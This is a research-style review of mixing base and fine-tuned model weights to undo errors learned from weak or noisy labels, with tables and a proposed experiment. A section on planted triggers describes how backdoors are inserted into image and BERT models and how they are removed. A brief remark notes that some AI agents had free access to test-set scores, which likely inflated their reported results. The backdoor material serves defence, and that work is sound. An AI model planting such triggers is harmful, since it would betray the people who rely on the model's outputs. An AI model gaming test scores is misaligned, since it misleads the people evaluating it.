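The experiments used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labeled by human annotators. On the CIFAR-10 version with the most wrong labels (about 40%), averaging the weights cut the test error from 46.8% to 44.1%. On a version with about 17% wrong labels, it cut the error from 28.6% to 24.8%. With the original, clean labels, the error fell by only 0.7 points, from 9.8% to 9.1%. On the version of CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, the error fell from 58.7% to 53.2%.

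The test labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, so these figures do not measure ground-truth accuracy. On the worst version of CIFAR-10, a model that always gave the true answer would still have had an error of about 40%. Averaging removed 2.7 of the roughly seven percentage points of error above that level.

Averaging the weights worked because memorized answers were unstable. The network changed its answer from one pass to the next about twice as often on mislabelled training images as on correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancelled much of this fluctuation. It lowered the training error on the correctly labelled images and raised it on the mislabelled ones, so the averaged model had memorized less.

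Averaging also changed the best time to stop training. On the worst version of CIFAR-10, a single network peaked in accuracy after about 5 passes and then declined, but the averaged network kept improving until about pass 50. When the researchers chose the stopping point by the single network's accuracy, averaging gained only 0.7 points instead of 2.7. A developer who plans to mix a model with its base might stop fine-tuning too soon if they evaluate only the unmixed model.

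This mechanism is unlikely to correct systematic errors. If a student learns to reject long answers, it will probably do so at every later stage of training, and averaging those stages will preserve the tendency. Mixing with the base model could still weaken that tendency.

### The path itself, with random errors

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, measured accuracy along the straight line in weight space from pretrained CLIP to a version fine-tuned on partly random labels. They kept CLIP's caption-based final layer and fine-tuned the rest until the model matched nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones.

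On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, test accuracy rose as α increased from 0, reached a peak and then fell. At small α, the models' predictions came to match the correct training labels but not the wrong ones. Agreement with the wrong labels rose only at larger α, as test accuracy fell. Interpolation thus reproduced the order in which networks fit correct and wrong labels during training. Mozafari and colleagues call this "post-training early stopping".

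The peak shows recovery from a large loss in accuracy. With 40% random errors, the fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 76.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% for a version fine-tuned only on the correctly labelled images. With 60% random errors, the scores were 51.9% and 98.4%. Forgetting alone could not explain a loss of this size, because Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolation improved CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.8 points when all the labels were correct.

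It may seem odd that interpolation can separate true patterns from memorized errors when it shrinks every weight change by the same factor. The explanation is that answers change only when a margin crosses zero. Take two test images and suppose that scores mix linearly:

- The base model gets the first image right with a margin of 1. Fine-tuning adds 3 to the margin through true patterns and subtracts 5 through memorized errors that affect similar images. The mixture's margin is 1 + 3α − 5α, so its answer is right for any α below 1/2.
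- The base model gets the second image wrong with a margin of −1. Fine-tuning adds 3 through true patterns, and no memorized errors interfere. The mixture's margin is −1 + 3α, so its answer is right for any α above 1/3.

Each of the original models gets one of the two images right. A mixture with α between 1/3 and 1/2 gets both right, even though it scales down the errors and the true patterns by the same proportion.

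The experiment is the most direct evidence that interpolation can undo the effects of wrong labels, but its conditions were favourable. The errors were random, the datasets had ten categories and the model had memorized nearly all the training data. A model trained on weak labels for only a few passes has memorized less, so interpolation has less to remove. If its supervisor's errors are also easy to learn, they may appear as early as the task skill does when the weights move from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

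### Subtracting the errors instead of shrinking everything

The main subject of the same study is a method that tries to remove the errors and leave the skill alone. Mozafari and colleagues call it CUTS, for "corrective unlearning in task space". It treats the total weight change in fine-tuning as the sum of a clean part $s$, which comes from the right labels, and a corruption part $c$, which comes from the wrong ones:

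$$\theta_1=\theta_0+s+c .$$

Interpolation gives $\theta_0+\alpha s+\alpha c$, which shrinks both parts equally. CUTS aims for $\theta_0+s$, with all of the clean part and none of the corruption. It has to estimate $c$, and does so by deliberately making the model worse:

1. Collect a small set of images. In most of the experiments this was 2% of the original training set, which the researchers had held back from fine-tuning.
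2. Give every image a wrong label of the suspected kind. For random errors, this means a random wrong category.
3. Briefly fine-tune the finished model on these labels, which strengthens whatever the wrong labels had already taught it.
4. Subtract the weights before this step from the weights after it. The difference, τ, estimates the direction of the corruption part.
5. Move the finished model the opposite way, to $\theta_1-k\tau$, where the number $k$ sets the strength of the correction.

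For random errors, the researchers ran steps 2 to 4 twice with different random labels and averaged the results. They chose $k$ without true labels. For label errors, they looked for the value at which the model most often gave the same answer for images with similar internal representations, with a penalty if it stopped using some categories.

CUTS needs neither the original training data nor the base model's weights. The table shows its results for DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, at a label error rate of 40%. "Fixed swaps" means the researchers replaced certain categories with a particular wrong one. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that CUTS restored, measured against a model fine-tuned only on the correctly labelled images.

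| Dataset and errors | Fine-tuned on wrong labels | After CUTS | Fine-tuned on correct labels only | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 78.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 81.3 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed swaps | 83.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 73% |
| CIFAR-100, fixed swaps | 60.3 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 60% |

In these four cases, CUTS did at least as well as briefly fine-tuning the model on the same held-back images with their correct labels. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction did not help.

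CUTS also worked better on models with better pretraining. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, it restored 86% of the lost accuracy for CLIP and 81% for DINOv3, but only 42% for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and 21% for a network with no pretraining. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that better pretraining keeps the clean and corruption directions more separate. CUTS could slightly reduce accuracy when there was little to correct. With 10% random label errors, the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 93.4%.

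#### Do the errors have a direction of their own?

The researchers tested the idea of a corruption direction by measuring the cosine similarity between weight changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Fine-tuning on two unrelated sets of random wrong labels for the same images changed the weights in similar directions. Random errors therefore have a shared effect on the weights as well as many separate effects.

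Fine-tuning on correct labels moved the weights in a direction partly opposite to τ. The similarity between this change and τ was about −0.1 when the label errors were random and as low as −0.45 when they were fixed swaps. Subtracting τ is therefore somewhat like training on correct labels, especially when the errors follow a pattern.

The correction was also nearly at right angles to the original weight change, $\theta_1-\theta_0$. Moving back towards the base model therefore changes the weights very differently from CUTS, although both can improve accuracy. This result also complicates the idea that the weight change is the sum of two separate parts, $s$ and $c$. If $s$ and $c$ were at right angles, the cosine similarity between $c$ and the total change would equal the length of $c$ divided by the length of the total. A similarity near zero would then mean that the corruption part, $c$,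 is very short relative to the total, which is surprising for a model that has memorized thousands of wrong labels. Perhaps $\tau$ captures only the shared effect of the errors and misses the changes that store individual labels. The sum is a useful working model, but the successful corrections do not prove that it describes what happened in training.

#### The need to know the kind of error

CUTS works best when its user can imitate the label errors. On Clothing1M, a large set of shopping photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the researchers did not know the pattern of these errors, so they used random wrong labels. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on the same number of correct labels reached 71.6%.

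A weak supervisor poses the same difficulty. The most faithful version of step 2 would use only items the supervisor labelled wrongly, but if a question has only two possible answers, anyone who knows the label is wrong also knows the right answer and could train on that. A developer who suspects a particular bias could instead imitate it, for example by marking correct long answers as wrong. Interpolation doesn't require guessing the bias, which is its main advantage over CUTS.

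How well other repair methods work also depends on the kind of error. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared five ways of correcting an image classifier once the wrong labels in its training data have been identified. For most fixed label swaps, further training on the correctly labelled images was enough. For errors that depended on the image, it was better to also include the mislabelled images with new random labels, which disrupted what the network had learned from them. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, this came within about three points of retraining from scratch and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. Interpolation was not among the five methods, but these results are a reason not to assume that its success with random errors will carry over to systematic ones.

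### Planted triggers

A backdoor is an extreme kind of systematic error. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word or a patch of white pixels, to some of the training examples and gives them all the same label. The trained model then gives that label to inputs that contain the trigger but works normally on other inputs. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's label.

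Mozafari and colleagues planted a trigger by turning a small area in the bottom-right corner of some images white. The trigger worked on 100% of test items. Brief fine-tuning on correctly labelled images without the trigger hardly changed its success rate, because training on such images does not penalize the network's response to a white corner. CUTS, which used images with the trigger, reduced the attack success rate to below 2% for DINOv3. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell by about 4 points when 2% or 10% of the training images had the trigger, and by 16 points when 20% did. The researchers did not report accuracy along the path back to the base model for these triggers.

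Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used the base model to remove triggers from BERT. They assumed that the user had downloaded a tampered model for a task such as judging whether a film review is positive, and could also get the original pretrained weights from a trusted source. Their method keeps a random subset of the tampered weights, resets the rest to their pretrained values, and then fine-tunes the result on a few correctly labelled examples, usually 64.

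The mixing step is similar to interpolation, but each weight takes either its old value or its new one instead of a value in between. Averaging the weights over many random choices would match interpolation, but any single choice gives a network that combines weights from two models, which may work less well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the mixing step without the later fine-tuning, on film reviews with a trigger word. Keeping only about 30% of the tampered weights disabled the trigger but significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews. The later fine-tuning restored most of that accuracy, but the full method's results depend on correct labels, which a weak-to-strong experiment would not have.

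The loss of skill is unsurprising because BERT cannot do the task until fine-tuning has trained a new final layer. A base model that could already do the task might lose less.

The table gives the full method's average results on three kinds of review, across seven attacks. The method also resets the 200 word representations that look most suspicious.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
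|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.7 | 89.5 | 100 | 16.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.3 | 91.6 | 100 | 17.9 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 95.5 | 93.6 | 100 | 12.0 |

Fine-tuning the tampered models on the same 64 examples without mixing in the base model's weights left the attack success rate at about 100%, so the mixing was essential. Accuracy fell by about two points, partly because the researchers set a minimum accuracy for each task in advance and adjusted the share of tampered weights to meet it.

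The method worked less well on harder tasks. On two tasks that compare pairs of sentences, such as recognising duplicate questions, the researchers accepted a loss of up to about 10 points. With 64 correct examples, the attack success rate still ranged from 15% to 89%, depending on the attack. In one difficult case, it stayed above 70% whatever share of the tampered weights they kept. They suggest that every version of the tampered model that performs well in that region of weights may contain the trigger. If a supervisor's systematic error were tied to task skill in the same way, no mixture of weights would remove the error and keep the skill.

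A trigger is unrelated to the task, so a model can stop responding to it without losing anything useful. A weak supervisor's error, such as a preference for short answers, is harder to isolate because length may be correlated with correctness in the training data.

### Wrong answers that the base model already favours

The planted errors so far came from outside the base model, but a weak supervisor may make the same mistakes as the base model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes an experiment with wrong labels taken from the model's own answers. The researchers drew 96 answers to each selected problem, used the most common wrong answer as the label, and trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching that label.

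Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all of their labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had overfitted to the wrong answers.

The study did not interpolate between the trained models and their base versions. Interpolation may have had little damage to undo in Qwen. Llama had more to recover, but its base version already gave these wrong answers more often than any other wrong answer, so interpolation could at best undo the increase from training.

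## Evidence from weak-to-strong experiments, task by task

No published study appears to have interpolated between the weights of a base language model and its weak-label fine-tuned version and measured ground-truth accuracy along the path. But weak-to-strong experiments measure how well the two endpoint models perform on different tasks, and some also estimate how much the weak labels reduce accuracy. These results roughly indicate on which tasks interpolation could help.

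### The closest published tests

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, averaged the weights of several models fine-tuned on weak labels. They took pairs of small models from the same family, such as Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, had both answer the same questions, and labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. These labels were often wrong. On arithmetic problems where only one answer was correct, the label favoured the wrong one about a third of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, on each pair's labels.

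The table gives average scores on four reasoning benchmarks and on seven benchmarks that require searching for information. The averages combine three copies for reasoning and four for search.

| Model | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this fine-tuning | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single copy | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| One copy trained on all the labels together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Average of the copies' weights | 76.5 | 56.9 |

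Averaging three or four copies scales each copy's weight changes by α = 1/3 or 1/4 and adds them together. On search, the averaged model beat the best copy by 3.2 points, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from shrinking the changes and how much from combining them. Sun and colleagues favour combining as the explanation. One copy adapted its searches well but rarely checked what it found, another did the reverse, and a model that merged the two did a fair amount of both.

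One control comes close to varying α by rescaling a merged weight change, layer by layer, to match the size of another. The score on one search benchmark went from 36.9 to 37.2, compared with 28.9 for the original Qwen3-8B. The size of the change mattered little over that range, but two scores are not enough to find where performance peaks.

Burns and colleagues cited the research on interpolating with a pretrained model, but the only weight averaging they tried was the running average during training, which gave no improvement. They also tried several other ways of restraining fine-tuning, without significant gains:

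- **Stronger weight decay** pulls every weight towards zero during training. Since zero is not the base value, it can erode pretrained knowledge along with the supervisor's errors.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network during training, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one part.
- **Low-rank updates (LoRA)** restrict each layer's change to a small number of directions. A simple error, such as rejecting long answers, may fit within that limit.
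- **Training the head first** prevents a poorly initialized head from distorting the pretrained features. Their head already started from the output weights for "0" and "1", so there may have been little distortion to prevent.

None of these methods pulls the weights back towards their base values, so their failure is weak evidence about interpolation. Burns and colleagues cautioned that they had not tuned each method optimally, and expected that more thorough work on robust fine-tuning might give much stronger results. They also said that their students were bad at imitating the weak labels, and that regularization could matter more for students that can fit them well. Such students would also copy more errors, leaving more for interpolation to remove.

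### How much the weak labels cost

To estimate how much their student models lost by training too long, Burns and colleagues tested them against the true labels during training and picked the best stopping point. On language tasks, PGR at that point was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than at their usual stopping point, where agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. On reward modelling, it was about 5 points higher than at the end of training. A developer with only weak labels could not choose the stopping point this way. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also slightly exaggerates the gain.

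A point of PGR usually corresponds to much less than a point of accuracy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion, and in three comparisons the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 9.6 to 11 points of accuracy. With a gap of that size, 10 points of PGR is about one point of accuracy, similar to the gains from interpolating CLIP on familiar images. With a much weaker supervisor, the same drop in PGR would mean a larger loss of accuracy.

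On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it could not have been memorizing individual labels over repeated passes, and was probably learning the supervisor's general tendencies instead. Interpolation produced large gains for CLIP after it had memorized random errors, but those gains may not carry over to errors of this kind.

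#### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the training target. Their confidence loss replaces each weak label with a blend of the label and the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

$$\text{target}=(1-c)\times\text{weak label}+c\times\text{student's answer}.$$

If the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 but the student answers "incorrect", or 0, then with $c=0.75$ the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training favours the student's answer. The researchers used 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, raising $c$ from zero over the first fifth of training. They set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "correct", which assumes both answers are equally common.

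With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Choosing when to stop training by true labels instead of weak labels added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning with similarly large gaps between supervisor and student. When the student was not much larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

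Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels can therefore leave a strong model well short of what it could do with the same labels. This supports testing whether interpolation recovers some of the lost performance when the student is much stronger than its supervisor. But the confidence loss preserves answers from a partly trained student, which may already be better at the task than the base model, so mixing in the base weights could recover less than the confidence loss does.

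#### Truth inside the weak-label model

Another experiment suggests that the base model lacks some of the information needed to predict the true labels. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier, using true labels, on the internal state just before the model's final layer. On a subset of the language tasks, its accuracy averaged 72% for base models and 78% for the same models after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole network on true labels gave 82%.

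Weak labels thus improved the model's internal features, raising accuracy from 72% to 78% and closing 60% of the gap to 82%. The 78% was noticeably higher than the weak-label models' own accuracy, so their features contained information about the correct answers that their final layers did not use. Moving all the weights back towards the base model could weaken those features. An interpolated model would improve only if correcting the supervisor's tendencies gained more accuracy than any accuracy it lost from weaker features.

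#### Copied errors

On language tasks, chess and reward modelling, larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' errors, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. The implications for interpolation are mixed, because a larger base model has more right answers to contribute, but its weak-label version has fewer copied errors to correct.

The rate of copying also doesn't show how many errors are recoverable. In the invented example of 1,000 items, the supervisor is wrong on 400, and the weak-label model repeats 260 of those errors, or 65%. The base model was right on only 110 of the 260. All three models get the other 150 wrong, and on a two-way question, linear mixing cannot correct them. Separating the two groups requires the base model's answers, which a measure of agreement between the weak-label model and the supervisor doesn't include.

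### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues first tested this with linear classifiers on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They built supervisors that could use only some of the internal features of a mid-sized language model. The student could use all the features, so it could imitate any of these supervisors perfectly.

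The students improved little on these supervisors and copied many of their errors. When the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels, the students became much more accurate than the labels they trained on. A third test combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to that of the supervisor before the flips.

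If language models behave the same way after a short fine-tuning run on weak labels, ordinary training will already have removed most of the random error, and the error left for interpolation to correct will be mainly systematic.

The researchers then fine-tuned language models on sets of labels, each as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. Some sets had random errors. In others, the errors fell on the longest questions, the shortest questions, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it answered correctly with the most confidence. Results varied widely across sets. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

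These differences should also affect how well interpolation works. The base model is more likely to answer a question correctly and confidently when the ceiling model is confident, so interpolation has a better chance of correcting false labels on those questions. The base model probably contributes little on questions where even the ceiling model is unsure.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every question as someone's opinion, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Interpolation would be useful to test in this setting, because following the stated opinion gives a wrong answer exactly when the supervisor is wrong. It would help only if the base model followed such opinions less often than the fine-tuned model.

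Goel and colleagues measured how similar a real supervisor's mistakes were to those of the base model before fine-tuning. Across their 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where the mistakes were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Less similar mistakes also help mixing, but larger gains from fine-tuning make the weak-label model harder for a mixture to beat.

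### Language benchmarks

On the 22 language datasets, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with their largest students. The weak-label fine-tuned model is therefore a fairly good endpoint for interpolation. How good the base model is depends heavily on its size. On many of the seven tasks they tested, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on true labels, so these models already had most of the knowledge needed for those tasks in usable form.

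These very capable base models could contribute the most to a mixture. But when a base model is already more accurate than its version fine-tuned on weak labels, a mixture counts as recovery only if it is more accurate than the base model.

Recent open models are in between. The students tested by Goel and colleagues, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, reached 82.5% accuracy when fine-tuned on weak labels and 86.3% when fine-tuned on true labels, a difference of just 3.8 points. Either the model trained on true labels (the ceiling model) or the weak supervisor was right on 89.2% of questions, so weak supervisors also contribute knowledge that the ceiling model lacks. Goel and colleagues found that students fall back on their initial beliefs more often on new questions than on training questions. The weak-label model's test answers may therefore already reflect much of what the base model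 would add.

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, found little benefit from relying more on the student's own knowledge. The team used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B and saw the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. It then tried several changes to the procedure:

- It had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process.
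- It trained simple classifiers on the base model's internal state, using the weak labels, and dropped the roughly 10% of examples where a classifier disagreed most strongly with the label.
- It replaced the weak labels with such a classifier's predictions.

None of these consistently helped. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.135). The team suggested that ordinary weak-label training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's ability on these tasks, in which case interpolation would have almost nothing to recover.

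Two things limit this conclusion. The classifiers had learned from the weak labels, so none of the tests used the base model's own answers. The team also estimated that its two models were in the size range where Burns and colleagues saw little effect from the confidence loss. The null results are good evidence against large gains for an 8-billion-parameter student with a moderately weaker supervisor, but weak evidence about much larger gaps between student and supervisor.

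### Chess

Chess is the clearest case of weak labels making a model worse. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models to give the best first move in chess puzzles. The models had seen games between fairly strong players in pretraining, so they could suggest moves before any fine-tuning. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was close to the student in size. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and some of the larger students became less accurate than they were before fine-tuning.

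For those students, the base model does better than its weak-label version, so it must have solved some puzzles that the latter fails. The students could also have learned to copy the weak labels, since they trained for five passes over 50,000 puzzles with no early stopping. An interpolated model could even solve some puzzles that both models fail, since a chess puzzle has more than two possible answers.

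Shared errors could still limit the gains. The supervisor and the student were pretrained on the same data, which contained the moves players made, not always the best ones. Both models may therefore choose a natural-looking move that fails. A very small supervisor probably also makes many mistakes that a large base model does not, and a mixture could correct those.

Wrong labels may not cause all of the damage. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. Accuracy rose on the full range of puzzles, but on hard ones, with a difficulty rating of at least 2,000, it stayed about the same or fell slightly. The training had shifted the models towards easy puzzles even though every label was right. Reversing a shift like this could partly explain a peak on the weak-label path.

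Burns and colleagues also improved the weak-label fine-tuned model on chess puzzles by supervising in stages. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, but it helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. To be worth using on chess, an interpolated model would therefore have to beat staged supervision as well as the base and fine-tuned models it combines.

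### Reward modelling and chat preferences

Reward modelling had the most room for improvement. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%. That alone doesn't make interpolation promising, because the base model's head was copied from an arbitrary token, so its scores didn't reflect meaningful preferences.

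The base models contained some relevant knowledge that was hard to elicit. The researchers continued training them to predict the text of the chats, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised the PGR from later fine-tuning on weak labels by 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped fine-tuning at the best point, as judged by true labels, PGR reached 30% to 40%. The extra training presumably made the quality of a reply easier for the model to represent, although it also exposed the model to replies written by people or stronger models.

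Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of knowledge develops during pretraining. They took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages, and trained a linear output layer on each with preference labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters. Students from the earliest stages did worse than their supervisors, but accuracy rose above the supervisors' in later stages before levelling off. The best predictor of a student's accuracy was how well a linear classifier could read the preference from the base model's internal state. For Pythia on a dataset about harmless replies, this explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy.

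A model may not express a preference that a classifier can read from its internal state. In an extreme example with images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, to supervise output layers on two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% for output layers trained on true labels. Before this training, the DINO models had excellent features but no way to assign categories. If the output layer starts at zero and the rest of the network stays fixed, every mixture above α = 0 gives the same answers as the weak-label model.

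Wen and colleagues got better results from a base model's preferences by prompting for them directly. In one method their AI agents developed, the frozen base model chooses between two chat replies under several prompts, with the replies shown in both orders. The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of items and combines the supervisor's labels with the base model's choices by Bayes' rule, giving those choices more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. Fine-tuning on the corrected labels, with two rounds of re-estimation, gave a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. This figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could check their test-set scores as often as they liked.

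The method sets the reliance on the base model separately for each item, while interpolation applies one α to every item. At production scale, where the base model's preferences were weak, the method gained only 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. The researchers asked only for a single-token choice between A and B, and they suspect a better way of asking would have revealed stronger preferences.

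If scores mix linearly, slight preferences in the base model produce a distinctive accuracy curve. Suppose the base model prefers the right answer by a margin of 0.1 and the weak-label model prefers a wrong answer by a margin of 1. The mixture is right only when α, the weight on the weak-label model, is below about 0.09. If most items are like this, accuracy stays almost constant as α falls from 1 to about 0.1, then moves quickly to the base model's level.

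### Mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. One method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before fine-tuning. It worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those answers were much less accurate. The other method, which was the agents' best on chat preferences, worked on both.

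Whether a student's base version can correct a supervisor depends on how accurate the base version is on the particular task, in the format the experiment uses. The student's size or general quality does not determine this, since the same pair of models produced both results. With these models, interpolation should be more promising for checking mathematics than for checking code, though it could still fail on mathematics if the base and fine-tuned models make the same mistakes.

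### The curve to expect for each task

The table combines these results with the algebra of mixing. Its last two columns are inferences based on the assumption that no loss barrier separates the two models.

| Task | Base model | Weak-label model | Likely overlap of errors (inference) | Predicted curve (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks, smaller students of Burns and colleagues | Poor without fine-tuning | Better than its supervisor | Hard to judge, because many base answers are guesses | Trade, with the best accuracy at or near α = 1 |
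| Language benchmarks, recent models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 75.1% on average | 82.5% on average | Varies by task | Small peak near α = 1 where overlap is low, otherwise a trade |
| Language benchmarks, largest students with very weak supervisors | Good, sometimes close to the ceiling | Well below the ceiling after ordinary fine-tuning | Fairly low | Recovery, with a peak in the middle or nearer the base model |
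| Chess, very weak supervisor | Good, sometimes the better end | PGR near zero | Moderate, from shared game records | Recovery possible, with a peak nearer the base model |
| Chess, supervisor close to the student in size | Good for larger models | PGR sometimes above 40% | Higher | Small peak nearer α = 1, or a trade |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | No meaningful preferences | PGR about 10% | Undefined until the base model can answer | No recovery |
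| Chat preferences, 4-billion-parameter student | Informative over several prompts | PGR about 0.2 with most standard methods | Moderate | Small peak possible, but less gain than correcting labels item by item |
| Chat preferences, production model | Faint preferences | Little changed by corrected labels | Unclear | Nearly flat until α is close to 0 |
| Checking mathematics | Informative | PGR about 0.2 with most standard methods | Moderate | Small peak possible |
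| Checking code | Much weaker than on mathematics | PGR about 0.2 with most standard methods | Hard to judge, because the base model is often unreliable | Trade, or nearly flat if the base model has low confidence |
| ImageNet, DINO students with AlexNet as supervisor | Good features but no categories | 60.7% and 64.2% | Undefined | Flat above α = 0 if the output layer starts at zero |

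## How to trace the path and choose a mixture without true labels

Researchers could test these predictions with a few dozen ordinary fine-tuning runs on public datasets and open models. Applying the result is harder, because a developer who has only weak labels cannot tell where the accuracy curve peaks.

### The experiment

1. Choose one supervisor and one larger base model, and measure the base model's accuracy on many tasks with two possible answers. Keep three tasks: one on which the base model nearly matches a version fine-tuned on true labels, one on which it is about halfway between guessing and that ceiling, and one on which it does little better than guessing.
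2. Give the base model a usable output, for example by copying the weights for the tokens "0" and "1" into the classification head and explaining both in the prompt.
3. Divide each dataset into four parts, for training the supervisor, training the student, choosing α and the final test.
4. Fine-tune three copies of the base model on the same questions. One copy gets the supervisor's labels and one gets the true labels. The third gets true labels with random flips, as many as the supervisor made errors. Save the weights at regular intervals, and repeat everything with three random seeds.
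5. Mix each finished model with the base model at α = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and record every mixture's scores on every test item.
6. Report ground-truth accuracy separately for items that the supervisor gets right and items that it gets wrong.

This takes 27 fine-tuning runs. The task on which the base model performs poorly is a check, because a clear peak there could hardly come from the base model's knowledge.

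Juneja and colleagues used the same spacing of α for their BERT models and tested every mixture on one fixed sample of 512 items. That sample is too small here because the gain from mixing may be only one percentage point, while the standard error on 512 items is 1.8 points at 80% accuracy.

The table applies step 6 to the invented example of 1,000 items. The last row shows the mixture that regains 60 of the correct answers lost to supervisor errors but loses 30 that depended on task skill.

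| Model | Accuracy where supervisor is right (600 items) | Accuracy where supervisor is wrong (400 items) | Overall accuracy | Agreement with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.7% | 55.0% | 62% | 58% |
| Weak-label model | 93.3% | 35.0% | 70% | 82% |
| Mixture at α = 0.5 | 88.3% | 50.0% | 73% | 73% |

With these group sizes, a mixture raises overall accuracy only if it gains more than 1.5 points where the supervisor is wrong for every point it loses where the supervisor is right. A gain where the supervisor is wrong proves little by itself. Random guessing would score 50% there, compared with the weak-label model's 35%, so mixing in a base model that performs at chance could also raise accuracy on those examples.

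### What each control rules out

A peak in the curve could be an ordinary benefit of combining two models. Averaging the two models' output scores at the same values of α tests this. If averaging outputs does as well, the only advantage of averaging weights is running one model instead of two. Oh, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on a small CLIP model in *DaWin*, a study of choosing α separately for each input. Weight interpolation scored 79.1% on ImageNet and 51.0% on the shifted test sets, and averaging outputs scored 79.0% and 51.8%. Weight interpolation did not do better on the shifted sets, although Lin and colleagues offer a theory of why it should under distribution shift.

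Mixing might also be equivalent to training for less time. The saved weights from step 4 can test this if each mixture's ground-truth accuracy is compared with that of the saved model that agrees with the supervisor equally often. On two-way questions, the more accurate of the two must be better both on the items the supervisor labeled correctly and on those it labeled incorrectly. At 76% agreement, for example, one model might get 540 of the 600 correctly labeled items and 180 of the 400 incorrectly labeled ones, for 72% overall, while another gets 560 and 200, for 76%. If no mixture beats its matched saved model, early stopping explains the gain. A few short runs with complete learning-rate schedules would make the comparison fairer, because a model saved midway through a long run has missed the small final steps.

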